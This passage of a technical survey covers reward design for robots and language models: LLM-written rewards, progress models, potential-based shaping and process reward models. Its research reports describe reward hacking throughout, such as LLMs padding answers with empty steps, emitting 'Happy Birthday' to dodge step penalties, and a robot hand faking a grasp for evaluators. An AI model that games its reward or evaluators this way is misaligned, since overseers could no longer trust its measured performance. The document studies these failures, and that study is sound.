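The runs' final rewards differed mainly in their weights. Ma and colleagues took two of the poorer rewards and adjusted only the weights until each reward correlated almost perfectly with the best run's reward over a sample of driving. One retrained agent improved. The other gained places but hit more cars, so a near-perfect correlation still allowed a different style of driving.

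### Which parts of the loop matter

Since Eureka, researchers have added search trees, evolving populations of rewards, automatic critics and other components. Each team tested its additions on its own tasks, with its own language model and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, rebuilds 14 of these methods in one piece of software, BIRD, and compares six of them on equal terms. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except for CARD's, which trained four. The 21 tasks came from Meta-World, HumanoidBench, a standard set of tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and Assistax, in which a robot arm helps a person with activities such as eating and brushing teeth.

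REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four suites. The other methods had no consistent ranking, except that CARD did worse than the rest. CARD used a tenth of the training, and its shortfall was smaller than that would suggest. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because after its first attempt the language model mostly adjusted the reward's weights and seldom changed its structure.

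The team then switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- **Judging the best checkpoint.** Software saves each policy at several points in training and evaluates the version that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one.
- **Summarised feedback.** The language model reads a summary of the results.
- **Task success as the score.** The search ranks rewards by whether the policy did the task.
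- **A short memory.** The language model sees the previous four turns of the exchange.

The other 26 showed no clear benefit. They include written tips on reward engineering, larger populations, and Eureka's term-by-term training statistics. Thirty tests with 95% intervals would produce about one apparent benefit by chance, so one of the four benefits found may not be real.

The researchers also built two methods from simple parts. They started with RDA, which has no access to the task metric and uses a vision-language model as a judge to score frames from each policy's behaviour. After trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, they made five additions to create ERA-U: the language model writes its plan before the code, software picks the best checkpoint, the judge gives a continuous score, the judge receives numerical data about the robot as well as images, and a new reward replaces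 the old one only if it does better. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own reward instead of the judge's score.

ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and the ranking held when the team excluded the tasks used in development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA, but older methods had the highest average on seven tasks. The researchers present the two recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices can achieve a lot, and they expect others to surpass them.

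### High scores and strange behaviour

To check what the scores meant, two of the paper's authors watched 257 video clips of trained policies. They rated how fully the robot completed the task in each clip and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's measure for the same episodes, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation can be read like Kendall's tau, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

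| Suite | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo exercises | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two weakest correlations have opposite causes. In Assistax, people's ratings were more generous than the benchmark's scores because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. In HumanoidBench, people's ratings were harsher because the reward gives points for moving forward upright, and the raters did not consider the result walking. These clips included the nine high-scoring but unnatural policies mentioned earlier.

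One Assistax policy learned to scratch an itch on a patient's arm and scored well on the benchmark's reward, even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward already included terms for contact force. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to capture what the patient would prefer, but the search was not using this better measure.

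The ratings are weak evidence for fine distinctions because they came from only two people, who had also designed the study. The two agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 on the clips both had seen) but only moderately on naturalness (0.54). The main findings depend little on the raters' taste, however, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, and the force of 3 kilonewtons was measured rather than rated.

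### Diagnosing a bad reward

Wang and colleagues asked why rewards written by language models fail, and whether naming the fault helps repair it. Their main tasks were small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote rewards to add to the sparse reward for success.

The first attempts raised the average success rate on the DoorKey task from 2% to 58%, but agents trained on some rewards learned the task almost perfectly, while agents trained on others learned almost nothing. Repeated training on the same reward gave nearly identical results, so the variation came from the rewards.

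Two faults recurred. One was *reward flooding*, in which small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for success. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent went in circles collecting it, as the bicycle had in 1998. The other was misreading the interface, such as using the wrong number for an action or a variable that didn't exist.

The repair method trains an agent for 500 episodes and then checks the results against simple rules. For instance, if the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the software warns the language model of possible reward hacking and asks for a revision. The researchers removed parts of this feedback to find out which ones mattered.

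| What the language model received | DoorKey success | KeyCorridor success |
|---|---|---|
| No chance to revise | 58% | 31% |
| Success rate and average reward | 69% | 12% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of common mistakes | 88% | 71% |
| The same, plus the automatic diagnosis | 98% | 87% |
| (Reward written by hand) | 100% | 29% |

Most of the improvement came with the fixed list. The further gain from diagnosing the particular fault was not statistically significant on either task. In a stricter comparison, the language model received the list and a complete description of the interface before its first attempt, and the rewards used for training then had no interface errors. Across three language models and two tasks, the effect of revision ranged from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Much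 of the apparent benefit of debugging came from information that the model could have used from the start.

The diagnostic rules can also make a reward worse. On simulated running tasks, which have no yes-or-no measure of success, the software recorded a success rate of zero and returns of about 2,000. It therefore reported reward hacking every time, and the language model removed terms that had been working. On one of these tasks, a one-legged hopper, training longer on the simulator's standard reward gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for the full repair process. On two of the nine grid tasks, agents did best with no added reward.

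### Rewards from progress models

Reward code written by a language model needs variables, such as the position of a block, that may not be available on a real robot. Another approach is to train a model to estimate progress on a task from images, and reward the robot for that progress.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained such a model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people doing everyday tasks. Annotators marked the key moments in each successful demonstration, and software assigned evenly spaced progress values to frames sampled between them. The model sees images from before and after a stretch of movement, as well as the start and the goal, and predicts what share of the remaining work the movement completed:

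$$h = \frac{\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}}{1 - \Phi_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\Phi$ is progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 completes half of what was left, so $h$ is 0.5. When progress falls, the formula divides by the progress already made, so slipping from 0.4 to 0.3 gives −0.25. Dividing this way keeps a running estimate between 0 and 1, however many predictions the software chains together. Small errors still build up, so the system averages the running estimate with two others, one measured directly from the start and the other directly from the goal.

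Tan and colleagues show that the obvious reward, the change in estimated progress, favours staying in any state that looks nearly finished when future rewards are discounted. Suppose an arm has completed 90% of a task, and a final push either finishes it or sets progress back to 20% for good. If the arm earns each change in progress plus 1 for success, a good push adds 1.1 and a bad one loses 0.7, so pushing is worthwhile only if it works more than 39% of the time. The potential-based form instead rewards each step with $\gamma\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}$, where $\Phi$ is estimated progress. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding still at 90% now loses 0.009 per step, a discounted total of 0.9 if the arm waits forever. A failed push leads to the same total loss, so any chance of success makes the push worth trying.

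In trials on three real tasks, the full system succeeded 85% of the time on average. Without the potential form, it succeeded 41% of the time, because the robot reached a good-enough position and stayed there. Jeon and colleagues had also dropped the discount factor from their humanoid's shaping terms, with no visible harm. The results probably differ because the humanoid's shaping terms were tiny compared with its reward for running, whereas in this system full progress earns as much reward as success.

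Across eight real tasks, including inserting a block and completing a circuit, the robot reached 95% success, compared with 68% for a system trained on success alone. That system used a different learning algorithm, so the progress reward may not explain the whole gap. On ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were nearly equal, at 81% and 80%, but learning took about 30% fewer attempts with the progress reward.

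The potential form's guarantee does not protect against the model mistaking a near miss for success during training. To let the robot practise unattended, the software declares success when the same model estimates progress of at least 95%. In a separate test, the model correctly classified the outcomes of 93% of 180 attempts. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the model can give falsely high estimates in unfamiliar scenes, and offer an optional check that discounts progress estimates when those measured from the start and from the goal disagree.

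In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) took the success signal from the simulator and only the potential from a model. They showed a small vision-language model pairs of images, asked it which image was closer to the goal, and trained a network on the answers.

The answers were often wrong. On four Meta-World tasks, the model's accuracy ranged from 48% to 59%, while always picking the same side would score 49.5%. The model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. On three kitchen tasks, a different model scored between 60% and 75%. Even so, the potential sped up learning on every task, though only slightly where the answers were no better than chance. Adding the same kind of learned score directly to the success reward interfered with learning on three tasks.

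Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set. Shaping clearly helped once 60% of the judge's answers were right. When every answer was wrong, the agent started slowly but still learned to open the door, and it ended up ahead of agents with no shaping. They suggest that even misdirected shaping may have made the agent explore more.

Other designs borrow the potential form without keeping its guarantee. In *LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes a short critique of each attempt, and the robot earns reward as its camera image moves closer to the goal and to the critique in a shared numerical representation. Each change in closeness passes through a squashing function, tanh, and counts only at steps where the task is not yet complete, so the terms no longer cancel. Two gains of 0.5 followed by a loss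 of 1 should sum to zero, but after squashing they leave about 0.16, so an agent could gain reward by advancing slowly and retreating fast. *LAGEA* limits this risk by shrinking the shaping reward as the success rate rises. The paper reports average success 5% to 17% higher than the best earlier methods, depending on the set of tasks.

A robot's own record of successes and failures can also supply the progress signal. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to tell whether a given situation and action came from a successful or a failed attempt. If the classifier gives a probability $f$ of success, the robot earns

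$$r = r_{\text{success}} + \lambda \log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

with the logarithm capped at both ends. A probability of 0.9 gives a logarithm of 2.2, and one of 0.2 gives −1.4. The classifier keeps learning as new attempts come in.

This is not a potential, but Tsao and colleagues prove that it preserves a best policy for success if the world is deterministic and the method uses exact counts of past visits. In such a world, an action that has led to success from some state can do so again. If outcomes depend on chance, a successful attempt may have depended on luck, and the proof no longer applies.

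On a real arm, the method reached more than 80% success on three tasks, while training on success alone made no progress on two of them. A person labelled each success. With a large pretrained robot model in simulation, the method roughly halved the practice needed to reach 90% success. It needs some successes to learn from, which in these experiments came from a pretrained policy or demonstrations.

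### What people still had to supply

A language model can write 40 rewards in the time a person takes to write one, and a complete description of the interface prevents many of its coding errors. But someone still has to define success. On three of BIRD's four suites, the methods that used a metric during the search ranked candidates by the benchmark's own hand-written reward. The designer was now writing the reward used to judge candidates instead of the one used for training, and the flailing walkers exploited that hand-written reward.

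More rounds of search did not bring the rewards closer to that standard either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's, ignoring potential-based differences. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Closeness to the benchmark's reward also didn't predict success. The loop searches for rewards that train a given learner well, as Booth and colleagues' participants did, so the rewards it finds may be just as specific to that learner. BIRD used one learning algorithm per suite and did not test whether the rewards worked with other algorithms.

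Replacing the metric with an AI judge shifts the difficulty again, this time to making the judge accurate. On low-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as people's were. On high-scoring ones, its average error was 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1, while people's stayed near 0.23. Some of that disagreement may reflect faults in the benchmark, but a judge that becomes less accurate as policies improve is less able to guide the search when fine distinctions matter most.

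The BIRD team found that some errors came from the video clips and task descriptions rather than from the reward or the judge. Some task descriptions were inaccurate. In some clips, the camera angle hid the outcome that the model was scoring, but the model scored them anyway. People noticed the bad angles when they watched the videos, and the team rendered the clips again.

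## Step-by-step rewards for language models: theory and experiments

A program that checks the final answer to a maths problem gives a language model one number for what may be thousands of tokens of reasoning. If the answer is wrong, that number doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Process rewards address this by scoring the intermediate steps, but the model may collect them without solving the problem, much as the bicycle collected its rewards by riding in circles.

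### Text generation as a control problem

In the shaping theorem's terms, a language model's state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token or, in some methods, a whole step such as a line of working. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. Developers usually set the discount factor to 1, so a reward counts the same wherever it comes in the answer.

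If a developer gives every partial answer a potential $\Phi$ and rewards the model for each change in it, the middle terms cancel as before, leaving a total of $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_T$ is the finished answer. If every finished answer has a potential of zero, all answers to a prompt gain the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking stays the same. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves this for language agents with a limit on the number of steps, including agents whose tools return unpredictable results. The result still holds with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because adding the same amount to every answer can't change the best balance between reward and drift.

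The requirement that the final potential be zero is easy to overlook. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) adds a learned shaping score, written as a sum of changes in potential, to an ordinary reward model. Chu argues that the best policy stays the same because the sum depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the finished answer, which the policy chooses, and the proof doesn't set its potential to zero, so the shaping score is in effect a second reward for the whole answer.

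Chu's own results support the same conclusion. The experiments mainly used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward would therefore have had no effect. But the shaping score raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, from 84.3% to 90.8%, so the gain must have come from the part of the score that changes the ranking of answers. The gain may be a real improvement, but policy invariance doesn't guarantee that it is.

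Potentials that change during training also need care. A natural potential for a partial answer is the model's current chance of finishing it correctly, which changes as the model learns. Müller and Kudenko rely on the 2012 proof that invariance survives a changing potential. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a network to predict how much text a model has left to write, cautions that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. The two positions are compatible. If the software holds the potential fixed while it scores a batch, all answers to a prompt still gain the same amount, so their ranking within that batch is correct, but the 1999 theorem doesn't cover what happens over many updates.

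### Training methods outside the theorem

Many algorithms credit each token with all the rewards that come after it. In these algorithms, exact shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_t)$, an estimate of how well the answer was already going, from the credit for a token written in state $s_t$. This makes the learning signal less noisy, which can speed up training, but doesn't change the signal's average direction.

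Other algorithms handle step rewards in ways the theorem doesn't cover. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, sets the potential of an unfinished attempt to the outcome reward that a trial answer would earn at that point. Its process reward is the change in this potential. The paper treats the theorem as support for the form of the reward, not as a guarantee for the whole method, because GRPO's normalisation acts on groups of complete attempts. Normalising can also magnify small differences. If two attempts have process totals of 0.50 and 0.51, and these are normalised separately from the outcome, they become −1 and +1, as far apart as the normalised outcomes of a failure and a success.

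Rewarding a particular kind of action, such as checking, is riskier. Yi and Song prove that it can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 if it submits its work at once and 0.78 if it first runs a needless check that uses up its budget. A bonus of 0.05 for checking raises the second score to 0.83, so the worse choice gets the higher reward. Wang and colleagues add that even a milestone bonus given only once can change which attempt scores highest.

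### What comparisons can identify

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, adding a constant to all its scores doesn't change its Bradley–Terry predictions. The constant can differ between prompts, because people compare answers to the same prompt. This mostly doesn't affect training, since the language model only chooses between answers to the prompt it is given. But if a developer blocks every answer that scores below 3, which answers get blocked depends partly on constants that the comparisons don't determine.

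Comparisons of whole answers provide even less information about individual steps. Suppose the reward model adds up a score for each step, and a three-step answer has a total of 2. The step scores could be 2, 0 and 0, or 0, 0 and 2, or 5, −4 and 1. The model uses only the totals to predict which answer is preferred, so all three sets of scores lead to the same predictions.

In text generation, these alternative sets of step scores all differ by a potential. Each partial text has only one history, so its potential can be its running total under one set minus its running total under the other. The totals agree at the end, so the potential there is zero, as the theorem requires. If the totals differ by a constant for each prompt, subtracting that constant also makes the final potential zero. Whole-answer comparisons therefore leave open exactly the differences that don't affect which answer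 is best, though these differences do affect how fast the model learns and which step gets the blame for a mistake.

Comparisons of fragments can leave a more harmful gap. If people only compare fragments with the same number of steps, adding 0.1 to the score of every step does not change any predicted preference. But answers vary in length during training, so the same addition gives a 30-step answer 2 points more than a 10-step answer of the same quality.

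### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The usual method assumes that people prefer the fragment that collected more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people more often judge how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, an agent loses a point at each step until it reaches a goal. Two fragments each last two steps, so both total −2. One follows the best route, while the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than the best route would. Most people would prefer the first, but the usual method predicts a tie.

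The measure of a good decision here is the *optimal advantage*:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return available if the first action is $a$. The advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. If people compare fragments by total advantage, a network fitted in the usual way learns an estimate of $A^*$, which the developer then mistakenly uses as a reward.

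With a perfect estimate, the mistake does no harm. A best action always earns zero and any other action earns less, so an agent can reach a total of zero only by choosing a best action every time. Potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, $V^*$, gives the same reward. The agent doesn't need to look ahead, because the right action has the highest immediate reward.

A real estimate has errors, which matter when the agent adds up the estimated values. If some loop of actions has a positive total, the agent gets the highest return by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent does best to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, comparing an agent that treated the estimate as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080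 runs, and the sign of the largest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

They also found a partial remedy. When the comparisons included the period after an episode ended, when nothing more happens, the learned scores for the best actions moved closer to zero. The preferences in all these tests came from a program that followed the advantage rule, so the results show what happens if people judge this way. The evidence that people do comes from the group's earlier work.

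The argument also explains why it can make sense to train chatbots as if each reply were a separate episode, as developers often have, even though the conversation continues. Picking the highest-scoring reply is correct if the score is an advantage, because the score then already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. If the score is a reward, this approach ignores everything after the reply.

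For complete answers to a single prompt, the two interpretations predict the same preferences. The difference matters when developers add scores over turns. If every turn scores 0.2 too high, the error adds 3 more points to a 20-turn conversation than to a 5-turn one, which gives the agent a reason to prolong the conversation. If every turn scores too low, the agent has a reason to stop early.

A reward model trained only on finished answers can also be inaccurate when it scores individual steps, because unfinished answers fall outside its training data (Zhang, 2025, *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*). Zhang instead divides the finished answer's score among its words or phrases using Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings according to what each member contributes. The shares add up to the answer's score, so writing more phrases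 doesn't create more reward.

### When step scores reward padding

The simplest way to use a process reward model is to add up its step scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained the model using PPO with a reward for correct answers, to which they added either a learned outcome score or learned step scores. Neither addition improved on the correctness reward alone. The outcome score made little difference, probably because the program already checked which answers were right.

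The step scores made the model worse. Its answers grew longer, with many more steps, some of them only a single word or an emoji. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. It then wrote a long run of meaningless steps that scored between 0.1 and 0.2 each, and the answer's return was 146.42. Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by adding nonsense steps to correct solutions or repeating a step in the middle. Both changes raised the return far above the original's.

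Their two fixes limit the total reward an answer can receive. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so only steps that score below the threshold affect the total, by reducing it. *Delta* uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, and the last step receives only the reward for a correct answer.

A three-step example shows why these repairs work. Suppose a scoring model rates the chance of success at 0.5 before the answer begins, and at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 after the three steps. A correct answer also earns 1. A padded version restates step two three times, and each restatement scores 0.8. A third version has the same padding but gets the last step wrong, which scores 0.1.

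| Answer | Sum of scores | Change in score, zero at the end | Clipped at 0.8 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, correct | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Padded, correct | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Padded, wrong | 3.9 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

Summing the scores rewards the padded wrong answer more than the short correct one. If each step instead earns the change in score, a restatement earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Even if the scoring model rated a restatement at 0.95, the next change in score would cancel the extra 0.15. Setting the final score to zero matters here too. Without it, the step scores would add 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to each correct answer's reward instead of subtracting 0.5, and the model could earn more by making its last step look convincing.

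Averaging step rewards instead of summing them doesn't solve the problem. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) based 40% of the reward on the share of steps that a checking model marked correct and 60% on its assessment of the whole answer. The model learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. If one of four steps is wrong, the share is 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises it to 95%. When a different formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step and scored one out of one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites three other studies that report needless steps or extremely short solutions.

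### DeepSeek's objections

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a reasoning model trained largely with verifiable rewards. The paper lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. A step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. Finally, a learned step reward leads to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model takes extra computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought the benefit in training was too small to justify the extra computing.

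In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the failure to adding up the step scores. Standard reinforcement learning does this, but people who use process reward models to choose among finished answers usually judge each answer by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues therefore made the lowest step score the return. They approximate this by giving the lowest score nearly all the weight, and leave the rest of the training code unchanged.

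They trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 the 7-billion-parameter maths model scored about 30% on average, below its starting 39.5%. One of their examples suggests why. The answer began with three planning steps, which scored well, followed by six steps of working that contained mistakes. Summing made the planning more likely and the working less likely, so the model learned to talk about a problem without solving it. When the lowest step score was used instead of the sum, every step became less likely, and the probability of the first wrong step fell the most.

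The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. The last column leaves out AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 33.5 | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 40.6 | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Lowest step score only | 45.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 45.4 |
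| Lowest step score, plus correct answers for a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 46.0 |

Training on step scores alone did about as well as checking answers and reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. The paper gives 49.3 for the maths model trained this way, but its five listed results average 48.3. Combining the two methods did best on all three models, but the headline score of 53.3 depends heavily on AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, or nine more correct answers. On the other four benchmarks, the combination gained less than a point.

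Using the lowest step score as the reward also delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. Around training step 270, the maths model trained on step scores alone began replying "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or writing nothing at all. This happened in every run that used only step scores. An extra step can never raise the lowest score, so padding an answer doesn't increase its reward, but an answer with no working contains no bad step to lower it. The scoring model reads from left to right, so it scores the greeting without information about whether any working will follow. Robots have avoided penalties in a similar way. One simulated pendulum, for example, stopped its penalties by leaving its bounds.

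Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, but another appeared when the team doubled the weight on process rewards. The model began writing long, repetitive responses that ended with the correct answer, so the answer checker passed them. Training collapsed within five updates.

### Rewarding progress towards success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) instead reward a step for how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer, whether or not the step is mathematically correct. They estimate this chance by having a model finish the solution many times from that point.

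In one example, a search can keep only two partial solutions. One step takes a partial solution from a 60% chance of success to 55%, and another step takes a different one from 30% to 50%. A search that compares only the new chances ranks the first step higher, even though that step lowered the chance of success. If the search also considers progress, it can keep the second step, which raised the chance by 20 points.

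The model that finishes the solutions, which Setlur and colleagues call the *prover*, should differ from the model in training. If the two are the same, the progress rewards give the same average update as outcome rewards alone. A very strong prover can correctly finish almost any partial solution, so good and bad steps both appear to make no progress. When they used a strong prover's chance of success itself as the reward, the model in training learned to rephrase the question repeatedly, because the prover could still solve it after each rephrasing. A somewhat weaker prover can be more useful, as long as it succeeds after good steps more often than after bad ones.

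With suitable provers, adding progress rewards made training six times as sample-efficient as training with outcome rewards alone. Earlier process rewards with automatic labels had improved accuracy by only 1% or 2%. The experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

This method uses differences, as potential-based shaping does, but it isn't exact potential-based shaping. Over a whole answer, the prover's progress adds up to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start. A learner that credited each step with all later progress would therefore be using the outcome reward in another form. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress. That gives the model new information, but a badly chosen prover can then mislead it.

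Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) deliberately depart from the theorem in *SHAPE*. Their potential at each point in the reasoning is the share of trials in which the model answers correctly when forced to stop there. They add a discount factor that falls from 1 towards 0.9 as a stretch of reasoning gets longer. If the chance of success is already 0.8, a long stretch with a factor of 0.9 must raise it above about 0.89 to earn a positive reward, since 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8. If the chance starts at 0.1, the same stretch only has to raise it above about 0.11.

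Müller and Kudenko treated this effect as a fault in robotics, where it penalises small steps towards a goal, but Ai and colleagues use it to discourage long-winded reasoning once the model is nearly sure of the answer. They prove that every correct answer still gets a higher reward than every wrong one, however short the wrong answer is.

Ai and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on outcome rewards, using three models and five maths benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 54.7% on the weakest model, from 55.6% to 59.4% on the next and from 74.4% to 77.5% on the strongest. The answers were 23% to 32% shorter. An earlier progress bonus, MRT, also shortened answers but raised accuracy on only one of the three models. Ai and colleagues point out that MRT gives a correct answer a larger bonus for each stretch that begins from a low chance of success, so a model could gain by lowering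 its chance of success and then recovering.

Rahman and colleagues' best-known result supports careful checking rather than separate rewards for steps. Their checking model writes out a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole answer, but only the final verdict served as the reward. Training on these verdicts gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known correct answers and 44.1% for a checker that marked each step without explaining its reasons.

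One way of using the steps did help. It reinforces a step only if the answer did well and the checker marked the step correct, and discourages a step only if the answer did badly and the checker marked the step wrong. On three of the benchmarks, it averaged 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. It also needed a penalty on steps, because without one the model wrote solutions so long that the checker missed most of the errors.

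### Rewards for an agent's turns

A language agent may make dozens of tool calls before anyone can judge the result, so rewards for individual turns are attractive. There is less published evidence about them than about step-by-step rewards for maths. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos and had a judging model score each turn. This process reward encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage and reflecting on the work. After 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit, much as the robot arm held on to its brick instead of stacking it.

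Gradually reducing the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the damage. Roboticists likewise withdraw guidance as a policy improves. On three types of task, the agent trained with this schedule scored 0.568 on average, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained only on outcomes. Such a small difference gives little reason to think that the process reward improved the final edits.

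Yi and Song got clear gains without rewarding individual turns. They trained a small controller to decide what a language agent should do next, such as retrieve information, draft, check, revise or submit. They trained it on recorded attempts, giving more weight to those that scored above average for the same task. They didn't reward checking itself, so it became more common only if it appeared in better attempts.

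Compared with baseline controllers, quality rose by 18.2 percentage points on a customer-service test adapted from τ-bench, by 13.2 points on a database test and by 10 points on coding. Each test had only 20 new tasks, scored by the same procedure that had supplied the training reward. The study also didn't compare outcome rewards with potential-based ones, so it shows that an agent can improve without step rewards but not whether step rewards would have helped.

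Coding tasks allow a compromise between rewarding steps and rewarding only results, because a program can run the finished code. The survey of reward models describes Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the code works. The agent can't make up for a failed program with impressive intermediate steps, but it also gets no reward for good reasoning on problems it never solves.

### Why a step is harder to score than a distance

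A robot's simulator fixes the length of each time step, so the robot can't turn one second of motion into a thousand rewarded steps. A language model's own output determines where one step of reasoning ends and the next begins, so the model could split, merge or omit steps to raise its reward, depending on the reward formula. A reward based on changes in a potential removes the gain from extra steps, but the developer still has to find a meaningful potential.

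Distance to a goal depends only on where the gripper and the cube are, but the value of a line of reasoning also depends on which model continues it. This is why Setlur and colleagues got different rewards from different provers, the models that continue the reasoning. Correctness is a poor substitute for value, because restating the question is correct but achieves nothing, while a wrong attempt may lead a model to the right method.

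Even judging whether a step is correct is difficult. PRM800K, the most widely used set of human labels, took 800,000 judgements to cover 12,000 problems. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves and found that a single automatic check matched their labels on 76% of steps, while a majority vote of 16 checks matched on 89%. Giving the checker the correct final answer produced worse training data than the vote did, because the checker tended to mark faulty steps as correct when they led to a right answer and sound steps as wrong when they came before a wrong one.

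*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a broader failure of step-by-step rewards. The researchers divided answers into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit markers, and tried scores based on the model's own uncertainty, rules that checked intermediate values, and a judging model. None of these helped on either of two datasets, with models of three sizes. Signals that looked plausible suited only one kind of problem. For example, a score designed for linear algebra was of little use for logic.

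Formal proof checking comes closest to a physical measurement. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can identify the exact step where a proof fails. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that rises while a proof is free of errors and collapses at the first mistake. The paper uses this potential as a model for a good step reward but claims no guarantee, because nobody knows the true chance that an unfinished proof will succeed. Lean can confirm that every step so far is valid, but valid steps may still not lead to a complete proof.

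## Learned and combined rewards for language agents under heavy optimisation

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object without writing a reward for grasping. People compared pairs of short video clips, and the researchers fitted a reward model to their choices and used it to train the hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand learned to hover in front of the object so that, from the camera's position, it appeared to be grasping it.

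Even a reward network that predicted the evaluators' judgments perfectly could have trained the hand to behave this way, because the evaluators judged depth from flat video and the network learned their mistakes. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

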